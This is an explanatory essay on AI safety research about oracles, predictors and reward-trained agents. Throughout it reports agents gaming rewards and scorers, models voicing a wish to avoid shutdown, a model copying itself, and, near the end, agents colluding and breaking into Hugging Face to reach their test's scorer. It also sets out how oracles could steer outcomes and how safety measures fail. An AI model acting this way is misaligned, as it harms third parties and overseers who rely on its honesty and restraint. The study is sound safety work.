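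On this view, more compute helps because it limits how far a hidden aim can distort the system's answers undetected. Given the data and the starting assumptions, each question has one correct probability. If the correct chance of a disaster is 30 per cent and the system's approximations can be wrong by 10 points, a hidden aim could push the answer as low as 20 or as high as 40 per cent without standing out from ordinary error. If they can be wrong by only a tenth of a point, the aim could shift the answer by only that much before it stood out. Alexander's predictor would gain in the same way, but it predicts what people write, whereas the Scientist AI is meant to estimate what is true.

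The design is also meant to prevent such an aim from forming. Bengio and colleagues would relabel human text as a record of what people wrote, and would never select a predictor based on the effects of its answers. They also want to limit the system's means of acting, so that it reports probabilities and leaves the decisions to others. They suggest using it as a guardrail for AI agents, where it would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if the chance was too high.

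A finite system never quite reaches the correct probabilities, so a guarantee about those probabilities gives little assurance about a predictor that only approximates them. The group's 2026 inequality addresses this gap by covering predictors at every level of loss, but it still depends on unproved premises about networks and training.

Christiano's argument raises a different problem, which is with the target itself. If the starting assumptions put most of the weight on theories with scheming inhabitants, more compute would bring the Scientist AI steadily closer to a corrupted answer. Its designers could choose assumptions that penalise slow or exotic theories, but they would have to get this right in advance, because the inhabitants would supply good predictions until the moment of betrayal.

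A user could also turn an honest predictor into an agent. Someone could ask the Scientist AI which of a thousand actions would most likely make a company richer, have another program carry it out, and repeat this every minute. The predictor would still have no goal, but the combined system would choose actions for their results, and more compute would make it better at choosing them. Accuracy protects people from a predictor's lies, but not from a user who asks for something harmful and gets a correct answer.

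### Error bounds for an imitator that asks for help

Another way to guard against bad hypotheses is to act only when the leading ones agree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, describes an imitator that does this. The imitator keeps a list of models of the person it is imitating and gives each a weight, which could start at two to the power of minus the model's length, as in Solomonoff induction. Before each action, it shortlists every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the engineers.

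For each possible action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it. Suppose there are two actions and three models.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it leaves the decision to the person and learns from what they do. It defers to the person less often as the models come to agree.

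This rule limits what Christiano's inhabitants could achieve. If an honest model is on the shortlist, a malign one can't raise the probability of any action above what the honest model assigns. It can only cause more requests for help. But with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the honest model would drop off the shortlist if malign models had an advantage of 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ to one.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency, where it learned to recommend restaurants to three clients who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't suit them. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4 per cent of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

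They also proved several limits that hold without assuming that the world ever resets after a mistake, as earlier proofs did. Let w be the weight that the correct model of the person has at the start:

- The correct model stays on the shortlist for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w.
- If the imitator's chance of asking for help at each step is cubed and the results are added up for ever, the expected total is at most s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³. Because this is finite, the chance of asking has to shrink towards zero.
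- As long as the correct model stays on the shortlist, the imitator's choices converge on the person's, and events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge.

The last result matters most for safety because it covers disasters of any size, whereas most earlier work assumed a maximum possible loss. If the person would never do something, the imitator will never do it on its own either, provided the correct model is among the candidate models.

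The guarantee is extremely weak for events that are merely unlikely. The bound on the imitator's chance of causing a bad event within t steps starts from t² × s, which is usually huge, and shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the person's chance. Even in a very favourable case, with two actions, 1,000 steps, w at 0.5 and α at 0.05, the bound falls below 100 per cent only if the person's chance of causing the event is less than about one in 10⁴³⁰⁰. At the travel agency, if every model started with equal weight, the limit on the total for requests would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the total could never exceed the number of steps, 32,768. The imitator did far better than the theorems guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues think better bounds may exist.

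Letting the imitator observe the person for a while first would help, because the correct model's weight, w, would grow as wrong models dropped out. If half the models confidently predicted a different next action from the other half, a single observation could nearly double w. In the worst case, each observation would eliminate just one model.

The proofs of similar behaviour also assume that the world reacts to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. A customer who trusts an email from a manager but ignores the same email from a program would break this assumption. The engineers have to choose α without knowing w. A person also has to remain available to answer questions, though less and less often.

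The hardest assumption to satisfy is that one of the models describes the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a human will be wrong somewhere. They think it plausible that if the closest available model gives a disaster a low probability, the imitator will too, but they haven't proved it. More compute would let engineers include more models and so match the person more closely, but each added model would leave less starting weight for the best one.

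## Oracles whose answers change what they predict

An oracle that can only give answers can still affect the world through people who act on them, as when an alarming forecast starts a bank run. If the oracle's score depends on what happens next, it can improve that score by predicting the outcome better or by making the outcome easier to predict. The second method requires only readers and a score that rewards influence, not a hidden planner copied from human text or a hypothesis about other universes.

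### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy roughly as a prediction that makes itself true. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the Biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh. Its people repented, and the city survived.

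*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought both cases into the theory of machine learning. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank's software may estimate that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely. The software needs no goal for this to happen, and nobody involved wants the default.

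People may react to an AI's prediction even if they never see it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, most of whom chose between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first box always held a dollar. The second held three dollars if an AI had supposedly predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Its contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always earned a dollar more. In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only the second box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided its contents. In another of the studies, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's.

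In the last study, people played five rounds against a fixed prediction, which was "one box" for some players and "both" for the rest. Accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because the players adapted. Part of the rise came from players who faced the prediction "both", since their second box was empty every time and they gradually learned to take the dollar. The forecaster would have seemed to be improving to anyone who looked only at its accuracy.

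### A bank with two honest forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below one half, savers stay calm and the bank fails with a probability of 0.10. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, and the probability is 0.98. The usual logarithmic penalty then gives these results:

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Expected penalty |
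|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Both 0.10 and 0.98 are honest forecasts of the bank's failure, because each matches the chance of failure once the newspaper has published it. But 0.98 carries a lower expected penalty, because the outcome is more certain. A system that uses its influence to lower its penalty would therefore forecast 0.98 and ruin the bank.

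If the chance of failure with calm savers were 0.01 instead of 0.10, the honest low forecast would have a penalty of only 0.06, and the same system would keep the bank open. The system favours whichever outcome it can make more predictable, whether or not people would like it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call the two ways of lowering the penalty "learning" and "steering." Either can produce a good track record, so the record doesn't reveal which one the oracle used. If the newspaper published a forecast of 0.98 for each of a hundred such banks, about 98 would fail, and the oracle would look very accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that a predictor can shape its data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

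### What a scoring rule can guarantee

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The logarithmic penalty and the squared error are both proper. But the guarantee assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that one author stated this condition explicitly in 1956 and that most later work has kept it.

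*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that forecasts cannot affect the outcomes they predict. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster would believe after making it. Such a forecast always exists if the chance of each outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, but may not exist if people react abruptly. For example, if a traffic jam has a 90 per cent chance when the forecast is below one half and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, no forecast can match the resulting chance of a jam.

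Even when only one forecast is honest, another may score better. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of heads is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the published forecast. The only honest forecast is 75 per cent, because 60 plus a fifth of 75 is 75. Under squared error, its expected penalty is 0.188. A forecast of 83 per cent raises the chance of heads to 76.6 per cent and has an expected penalty of 0.183. The penalty is lower because the coin has become more predictable, which outweighs the forecast being 6.4 points too high.

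Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes honesty the single best choice when forecasts have no influence) fails in some case like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, setting aside forecasts that rule out some outcome entirely. In 948 simulated random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to an error of about seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Forecasts may influence real readers more or less than they influence these simulated worlds, so this shows only that the errors can be more than tiny.

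A specially designed scoring rule can make the error on a yes-or-no question arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rule's stakes must vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained this way might become very accurate at some probabilities and inaccurate at others. The rule also doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing between several honest forecasts, as in the bank example. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

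*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a more hopeful result for yes-or-no questions. In a model that includes audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to manipulate, but somebody has to carry out the audits.

None of these results implies that the oracle would seek more resources. A steering oracle meets the first of the four conditions from the Riemann story, because it chooses an output for its effect on the world, but the effect it seeks may be a single bank failure. More computers would help it only if they could make the outcome more predictable before its prediction was scored. Oesterheld and colleagues leave for future work how much compute such an oracle would use to improve its ability to influence the world.

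### Training that rewards influence and training that doesn't

The theorems describe a forecaster that accounts for its own influence on outcomes when it maximises its score. Whether training produces such a forecaster depends on where the outcomes come from and how training uses them.

Training on questions that have already been settled is the safest case because, as with recorded text, an oracle can't score better by influencing the outcome. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) trained language models on how their forecasts for settled questions from the betting site Polymarket compared with the results, which improved accuracy by 7 to 10 per cent.

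An oracle trained this way might still understand that people will read its next forecast. If it looked for a forecast that would remain accurate after publication, it could settle on either 0.10 or 0.98 for the bank, but its training would give it no reason to prefer the failure. The appendix by Oesterheld and colleagues describes this as a kind of game in which the forecast and the system's beliefs adjust to each other until they agree. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* adds that a predictor wouldn't need a detailed model of itself for this to happen, because a vague belief that very good predictors exist might be enough.

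Training on live outcomes can also avoid rewarding influence. Ordinary training treats the outcome as fixed and calculates how a different forecast would have scored on it. If an oracle starts by giving banks like the one above a 0.30 chance of failure, about 10 per cent of them fail, and training moves its forecast down towards 0.10. If it starts at 0.70, savers panic, 98 per cent of the banks fail, and training moves its forecast up towards 0.98. The starting forecast determines where the oracle ends up, so an oracle that starts at 0.30 does not move towards 0.98, even though the penalty there is lower.

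Perdomo and colleagues prove that such repeated retraining settles down if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have only limited effects on the world. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that learn continuously. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which such methods settle at the point with the highest possible penalty. An oracle that started at 0.70 would likewise ruin banks without having been under pressure to do so.

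If developers instead train the oracle by trial and error, having it try various forecasts and strengthening whichever ones earn low penalties, it will move to 0.98 from either starting point because high forecasts do better. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can have this effect, and that the effect can also arise unnoticed from a search over training methods. Suppose a company tests ten versions of an oracle in ten different countries for a year and keeps the one with the best record. Each version may have learned in the ordinary way, but the company has selected for whichever one happened to set off bank runs. The consequence-invariance rule that Bengio and colleagues propose for their Scientist AI would forbid this.

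Compute matters most in this last case. A weak system that learns by trial and error may never learn how savers respond, while a stronger one could learn which wording frightens them. More compute would also help an oracle trained only on settled questions to model savers' behavior, but its training still wouldn't reward it for frightening them. In either case, the trained system might pursue something other than its score, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge.

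### A forecast that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the incentive through the design of the reward. They deliberately assume the worst: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

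1. Someone asks about an outcome that a machine will be able to check, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic scorer waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

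The oracle can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by persuading readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. If the bank would then have a 0.10 probability of failing, the oracle answers 0.10, and the savers who read this stay calm. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a causal diagram, where the world in which people read the answer has no influence on the reward.

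The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the oracle published a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 on its own therefore made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. An accurate public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, but the oracle's training did not reward that answer.

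This drawback can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. If an oracle reports that a dam would probably burst if nobody heard the forecast, the engineers know they need to act.

The design has other drawbacks. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, users lose that answer, and the oracle learns only from that one. People who lose an answer can't simply ask a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second one's reply. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The automatic scorer also has to withstand tampering. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model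 the system uses for planning. Users would lose no answers, but the result would depend on how well that model described a world without the answers.

The argument for safety also applies only to an oracle that pursues the reward. A system that had learned some other goal could still advance that goal by persuading its readers.

### Short answers and single questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that people have judged safe in advance, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. With only one word, a superintelligence would struggle to persuade people to release it, though it might succeed with a long letter.

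Even short answers can be self-fulfilling. The single word "fail" could start a run on a bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same whether or not people heard it. They consider the worst questions to be those where an oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The list of possible answers also has to stay short across several questions. Five bits allow 32 answers, and ten bits allow 1,024. If someone splits a ten-bit question between two oracles and can't score the first half until the second half arrives, the oracles might cooperate, each contributing half of a dangerous message. One oracle could do the same over a series of questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say it is crucial to base the oracle's reward only on its next answer and to settle that reward before asking anything else.

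This restriction prevents an oracle from using today's answer to improve tomorrow's score, but it doesn't protect the bank. The savers react to the forecast before it is scored, so even an oracle that optimizes only its score on this question would choose 0.98. The counterfactual design addresses this influence of an answer on its own score.

Low-bandwidth oracles have an advantage over counterfactual ones, because people can score them on results that can't be checked automatically. To find a promising research project, for example, a funder could pay for both the oracle's choice and a project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, using any method of judging the two.

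### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose another way to protect a single question, which is to settle the reward before the answer can reach the outside world. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward. BoMAI tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, and its answers could gain it power outside the room only after it had received its last reward for that episode.

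BoMAI is fully an agent, and Cohen and colleagues present it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. It may seek influence over the operator inside the room, but it gains nothing from influence outside the room.

That reasoning assumes BoMAI understands the arrangement correctly, but BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, this belief would fit its experience as well as the correct one. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the cell.

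Cohen and colleagues' solution is to penalise explanations that need a lot of memory during an episode:

starting weight of an explanation ∝ β^(memory cells it uses during an episode)

β is a number between 0 and 1, so every extra cell lowers the weight. Simulating a room should take less memory than simulating the room and the effects of the agent's actions outside it. Memory use is not penalised between episodes, so events outside the room can be computed then. The penalty therefore favours explanations in which the outside world does not change until the door opens, much as a preference for simplicity favoured Model N in Cohen and Hutter's later argument about planners.

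An explanation is "benign" if the rewards of an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode caused. According to the theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign explanations approaches 1 as β approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI comes to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

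The safety result relies on two main assumptions, besides the usual one that nobody tampers with the computer. The first is that the true explanation of the world is among those BoMAI considers. The second is that any explanation that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than the true one. In support of the second, Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This makes the assumption plausible but does not test it on an agent that could model the world.

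The theorem also gives no guarantee for the period before BoMAI's beliefs become benign. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which develops the same design, gives only informal reasons to think the agent would be safe during that time. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

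The sealed room also limits what people can ask. The operator has to score an answer before leaving, so the score depends on whether the operator finds the answer convincing, not on whether a bank later fails. This brings back the problem of persuasive falsehoods. Cohen and colleagues accept this and suggest having the agent argue against its own earlier proposals in later episodes, so that the operators become better judges. They consider a wrong but convincing answer a failure that people could survive and learn from, unlike a takeover.

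### A predictor that expects an AI author

An oracle that never tries to steer events could still produce a dangerous answer by predicting someone who does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as one of the most serious problems with using language models as oracles. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show next, where the camera stands for the process that collected the training text. The prompt is what the camera has shown so far. The model infers what sort of world probably produced that text, then predicts the text that would come next.

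Suppose a user wants help with AI safety and prompts the model with the opening of a brilliant paper. Assume that AI systems write 5 per cent of papers on the subject but are a hundred times as likely as people to write an opening that good. The chance that an AI wrote it is then

(0.05 × 100) / (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) = 84 per cent

The model would therefore mostly predict what an AI would write next. If it predicted that powerful AI systems would be hostile, it might output the advice a hostile system would give, and the user might follow that advice. A human author becomes less likely as the user asks for more impressive work. A prompt that presents a complete solution to AI safety as already published might even lead the model to infer that a malign superintelligence had deceived everyone.

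Cohen and Hutter replied to the story about a fictional AI that human authors don't know how to take over the world. That reply fails here because the model would be predicting an author with abilities beyond any human's. But the model would still have to be capable enough to write what such an author would, and today's models have no text written by a hostile superintelligence in their training data to learn from.

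*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests labelling training text with its date and web address, so that a user can ask for what a trusted human source would publish. But the model might assign some probability to a label being false, and asking only for what people could write gives up some of the ability that made the oracle attractive. The web contains far more AI-written text than it did when the proposal appeared in January 2023, so a predictor should now assign a higher probability to an AI author.

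The model could also conclude that it is predicting itself. Developers normally feed each word a model writes back to it as part of the text to continue. If the model recognises that text as its own, anything it writes next is a correct prediction of what it would write. It might recognise its writing by spotting its own mistakes, since recognising an error is sometimes easier than avoiding it, just as multiplying two primes is easier than factoring the result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that developers will probably fix this problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only predicts itself is useless. They would have less commercial reason to fix a model that predicts hostile AIs or starts to account for how its predictions affect the world.

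### Whether language models steer

Researchers don't yet appear to have tested directly whether a language model will adjust a forecast to make it come true. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, lists reflexivity, the effect of forecasts on what they forecast, among the risks. The closest experiments involve forecasts about a model's own work and behaviour.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asked five leading models to predict how well various research ideas had worked, including some they had proposed themselves. They were no more optimistic about their own ideas, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. This counts against simple favouritism, but the experiments had known results, so an optimistic forecast couldn't have helped an idea succeed.

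A model can most easily make a forecast come true when the forecast is about its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" rather than themselves worked just as well. Models that predict their own behaviour this poorly don't seem to be acting out their forecasts. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict some narrow aspects of it, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. This is a small example of performative prediction, though the change isn't evidence that the models were trying to make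 their predictions come true.

A direct test could use the bank example with real readers and small stakes. Researchers would train one copy of a model on questions whose outcomes are already known and another by trial and error on questions that are still open. They would then publish both copies' forecasts to people whose choices decide the outcome. If only the second copy moved towards whichever forecast made its readers most predictable, the training method would be the likely cause.

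## Evidence from trained systems

The arguments about oracles predict different things for different kinds of training. If Cohen and Hutter are right, a model that has only learned to imitate recorded text should show little sign of seeking power for itself, however large it is. Byrnes would expect such signs to appear as developers reward models for results, and Barnett and Gillen would expect them in agents that work on long, difficult tasks. Most assistants have had several kinds of training, so these predictions are hard to test separately.

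### Models trained only to predict text

Base models are trained to predict recorded text, with no later training on ratings or rewards, so they are the closest of today's language models to a pure oracle. The simplest way to look for goals in a language model is to ask it questions.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used language models to write a large number of questions, then put them to models of several sizes. Larger models more often gave answers in favour of acquiring resources and keeping their current goals. Training on people's ratings also led models to give more answers expressing a desire to avoid being shut down.

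The trend with model size fits the worry about the large-compute limit, but better imitation would also produce it. Suppose that 70 per cent of the AI characters in the training text accept an offer of more computers. A small model that has not learned this pattern gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and has an average log loss of 0.69. A larger model that has learned it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, which lowers the loss to 0.61. The larger model is more likely to answer "yes" only because it predicts the training text better.

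A model with the goal of getting computers for itself might give "yes" a probability of 0.95, but its penalty would be 0.93. Training on recorded text therefore works against a goal wherever the goal distorts the model's predictions, but not against a goal that the model merely attributes to a character.

Changing the character a model writes as would help to show whether a preference for computers comes from the model or the character. If the model writes a power-hungry robot that accepts the computers and a contented monk who refuses them, the preference probably belongs to the character. If the model steered the robot, the monk and a soup recipe towards computers, imitation would be a poor explanation. Questions addressed to an AI can't make this distinction, because the character and the model are both AIs.

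A base model's answers to questions are therefore weak evidence that it meets even the first of the four conditions from the Riemann story. They are better evidence of how it would behave if someone connected it to tools and asked it to play an AI.

### A predictor with a reward added

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by rewarding it for certain answers while limiting how far it can move from the base model's behaviour. They hope the model will keep the habits of the people it learned from. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that this limit may fail for a sufficiently advanced system, even if the people it imitates would never do anything dangerous.

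The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = average of ln(agent's probability for what it does / base model's probability for the same thing)

The KL is an average over what the rewarded agent does. If the agent always does something that the base model does half the time, the KL is 0.69 nats. If the base model does it once in 22,026 times, the KL is 10 nats. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can therefore turn a 1 in 22,026 possibility into a certainty, but it can never do something that the base model has no chance of doing.

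This would be a strong protection if the base model were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. But a good predictor rarely gives any action zero probability, particularly in an unfamiliar situation, and an agent seeking reward can find a very unlikely action and make it much more likely.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for a Bayesian predictor, of which Solomonoff induction is the ideal case. Suppose the data record a clerk's work at a hospital that has never had a power cut. The data fit the explanation that the clerk always does the job in the usual way as well as they fit the explanation that the clerk will do so only until the first power cut, then do whatever earns the most reward.

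The strange explanation is longer because it has to describe a power cut, the reward and a search for the best plan. If this takes 30 extra bits, the predictor gives the plan at least about a one-in-a-billion chance once the power fails. An agent could then adopt the plan while diverging from the predictor by about 21 nats. A real program would need far more than 30 bits, but the calculation shows why the divergence can be limited even when the plan is nothing like the clerk's behaviour.

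More records from before the power cut wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict those records equally well. A longer record makes simple new events harder to find, since many have already happened, but only extremely slowly. Under the theorem, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

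The result matters for scale because it casts doubt on whether even an excellent predictor can restrain a reward-seeking agent. An ideal predictor assigns some probability to every possibility, including those the agent could exploit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't aim for ideal Bayesian imitation as a restraint. The predictor may be harmless by itself, since it gives the dangerous plan only a tiny probability and its objective doesn't favor increasing it, but the reward gives the agent an incentive to pursue that plan.

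The theorem shows that an agent could earn nearly the maximum reward without moving far from the base model. This is dangerous only if earning that much reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward, and the agent can work that out. Real networks also only loosely resemble Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model.

### The teacher who learned to say nothing

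The experiment used the base form of Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the starting point for the teacher. The researchers then trained an agent to play the teacher by adjusting Mixtral's probabilities for the teacher's words. After each reply from the student, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

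The agent learned to say nothing rather than to be a kind or interesting teacher, and the student usually said nothing back. An empty reply sounds neutral, so it earned a reward of 0.5, and silent exchanges use so few tokens that many fit into one conversation. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also learned to leave one line break between turns instead of two, which made room for still more rewards.

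Silence was unlikely at the start, so the agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence because empty turns had become the pattern. A budget of 20 nats was enough to derail the whole conversation, even though an average of less than 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens suggests close imitation. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, empty turns remained about as common with 10 nats and became more common with 20.

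A language model acting as judge preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat agents' 85 per cent of the time, and to the 20-nat agents' 89 per cent of the time. It preferred the 10-nat agents' conversations to the 20-nat agents' 82 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues think this helps explain the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agents had moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's, which is the gap the theorem describes.

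This experiment isolates the effect of rewards unusually well, because the researchers kept the base model the same and changed only the training on top of it. The rewarded system chose words for their effect on what happened next in the conversation, which the base model's training gave it no incentive to do. The experiment doesn't show that the system sought resources. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that both the model and the training were too weak to test the full theory. In particular, they didn't confirm that the best strategies for earning reward are usually simple. They also used a single base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would restrain the agent better or worse.

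One proposal is to replace the base model with a cautious imitator that asks for help. If the correct model of the person is on the imitator's shortlist of candidate models, an agent that stays within a given distance of the imitator also stays within that distance of the person, so it can't do anything the person would never do. But nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for a human.

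Yufei He and colleagues (2025) looked for instrumental goals more directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They used a set of tasks called InstrumentalEval to compare models trained directly on rewards, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on people's ratings. In one case, a model given the task of making money began copying itself. The researchers expected models trained directly on rewards to pursue such unrequested goals more often, and their early results suggested that they did.

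The example fits instrumental convergence well, since a second copy could earn more money. But He and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in more than their final stage of training. A difference between o1 and another model could come from the rewards used in training, but also from o1's ability to make longer plans or from the text about AI in its training data. A model may also treat a written scenario as a prompt for a story about a ruthless AI.

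### Agents that could not pass their test

An accident in July 2026 came closer to testing the Riemann story. Many agents had goals they couldn't reach by permitted means, and they found a real opportunity to access computers without authorisation. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

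OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer security skills. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a program by using one particular flaw. For an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, this was unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those later took part in the attack.

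The investigators judged that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test was scored. They had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most of these agents gave several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
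| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials fit the instrumental convergence thesis most closely. Agents with different tasks all had a use for the same kinds of access, and some wrote that gaining general capabilities could help their peers. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful there.

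The agents had already worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the data the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had, without doing anything more. Their false belief about how people would judge their work turned a finishable goal into an open-ended one.

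The inequality from the Riemann story helps explain why so many took part. The model in that story had a problem it could solve, but an agent with an impossible task has almost no chance of passing honestly, so p is close to 0. It also has little to lose, so C is small. A break-in that would raise its chance of passing by only 5 percentage points is worthwhile unless the agent gives the harm a weight of more than 0.05.

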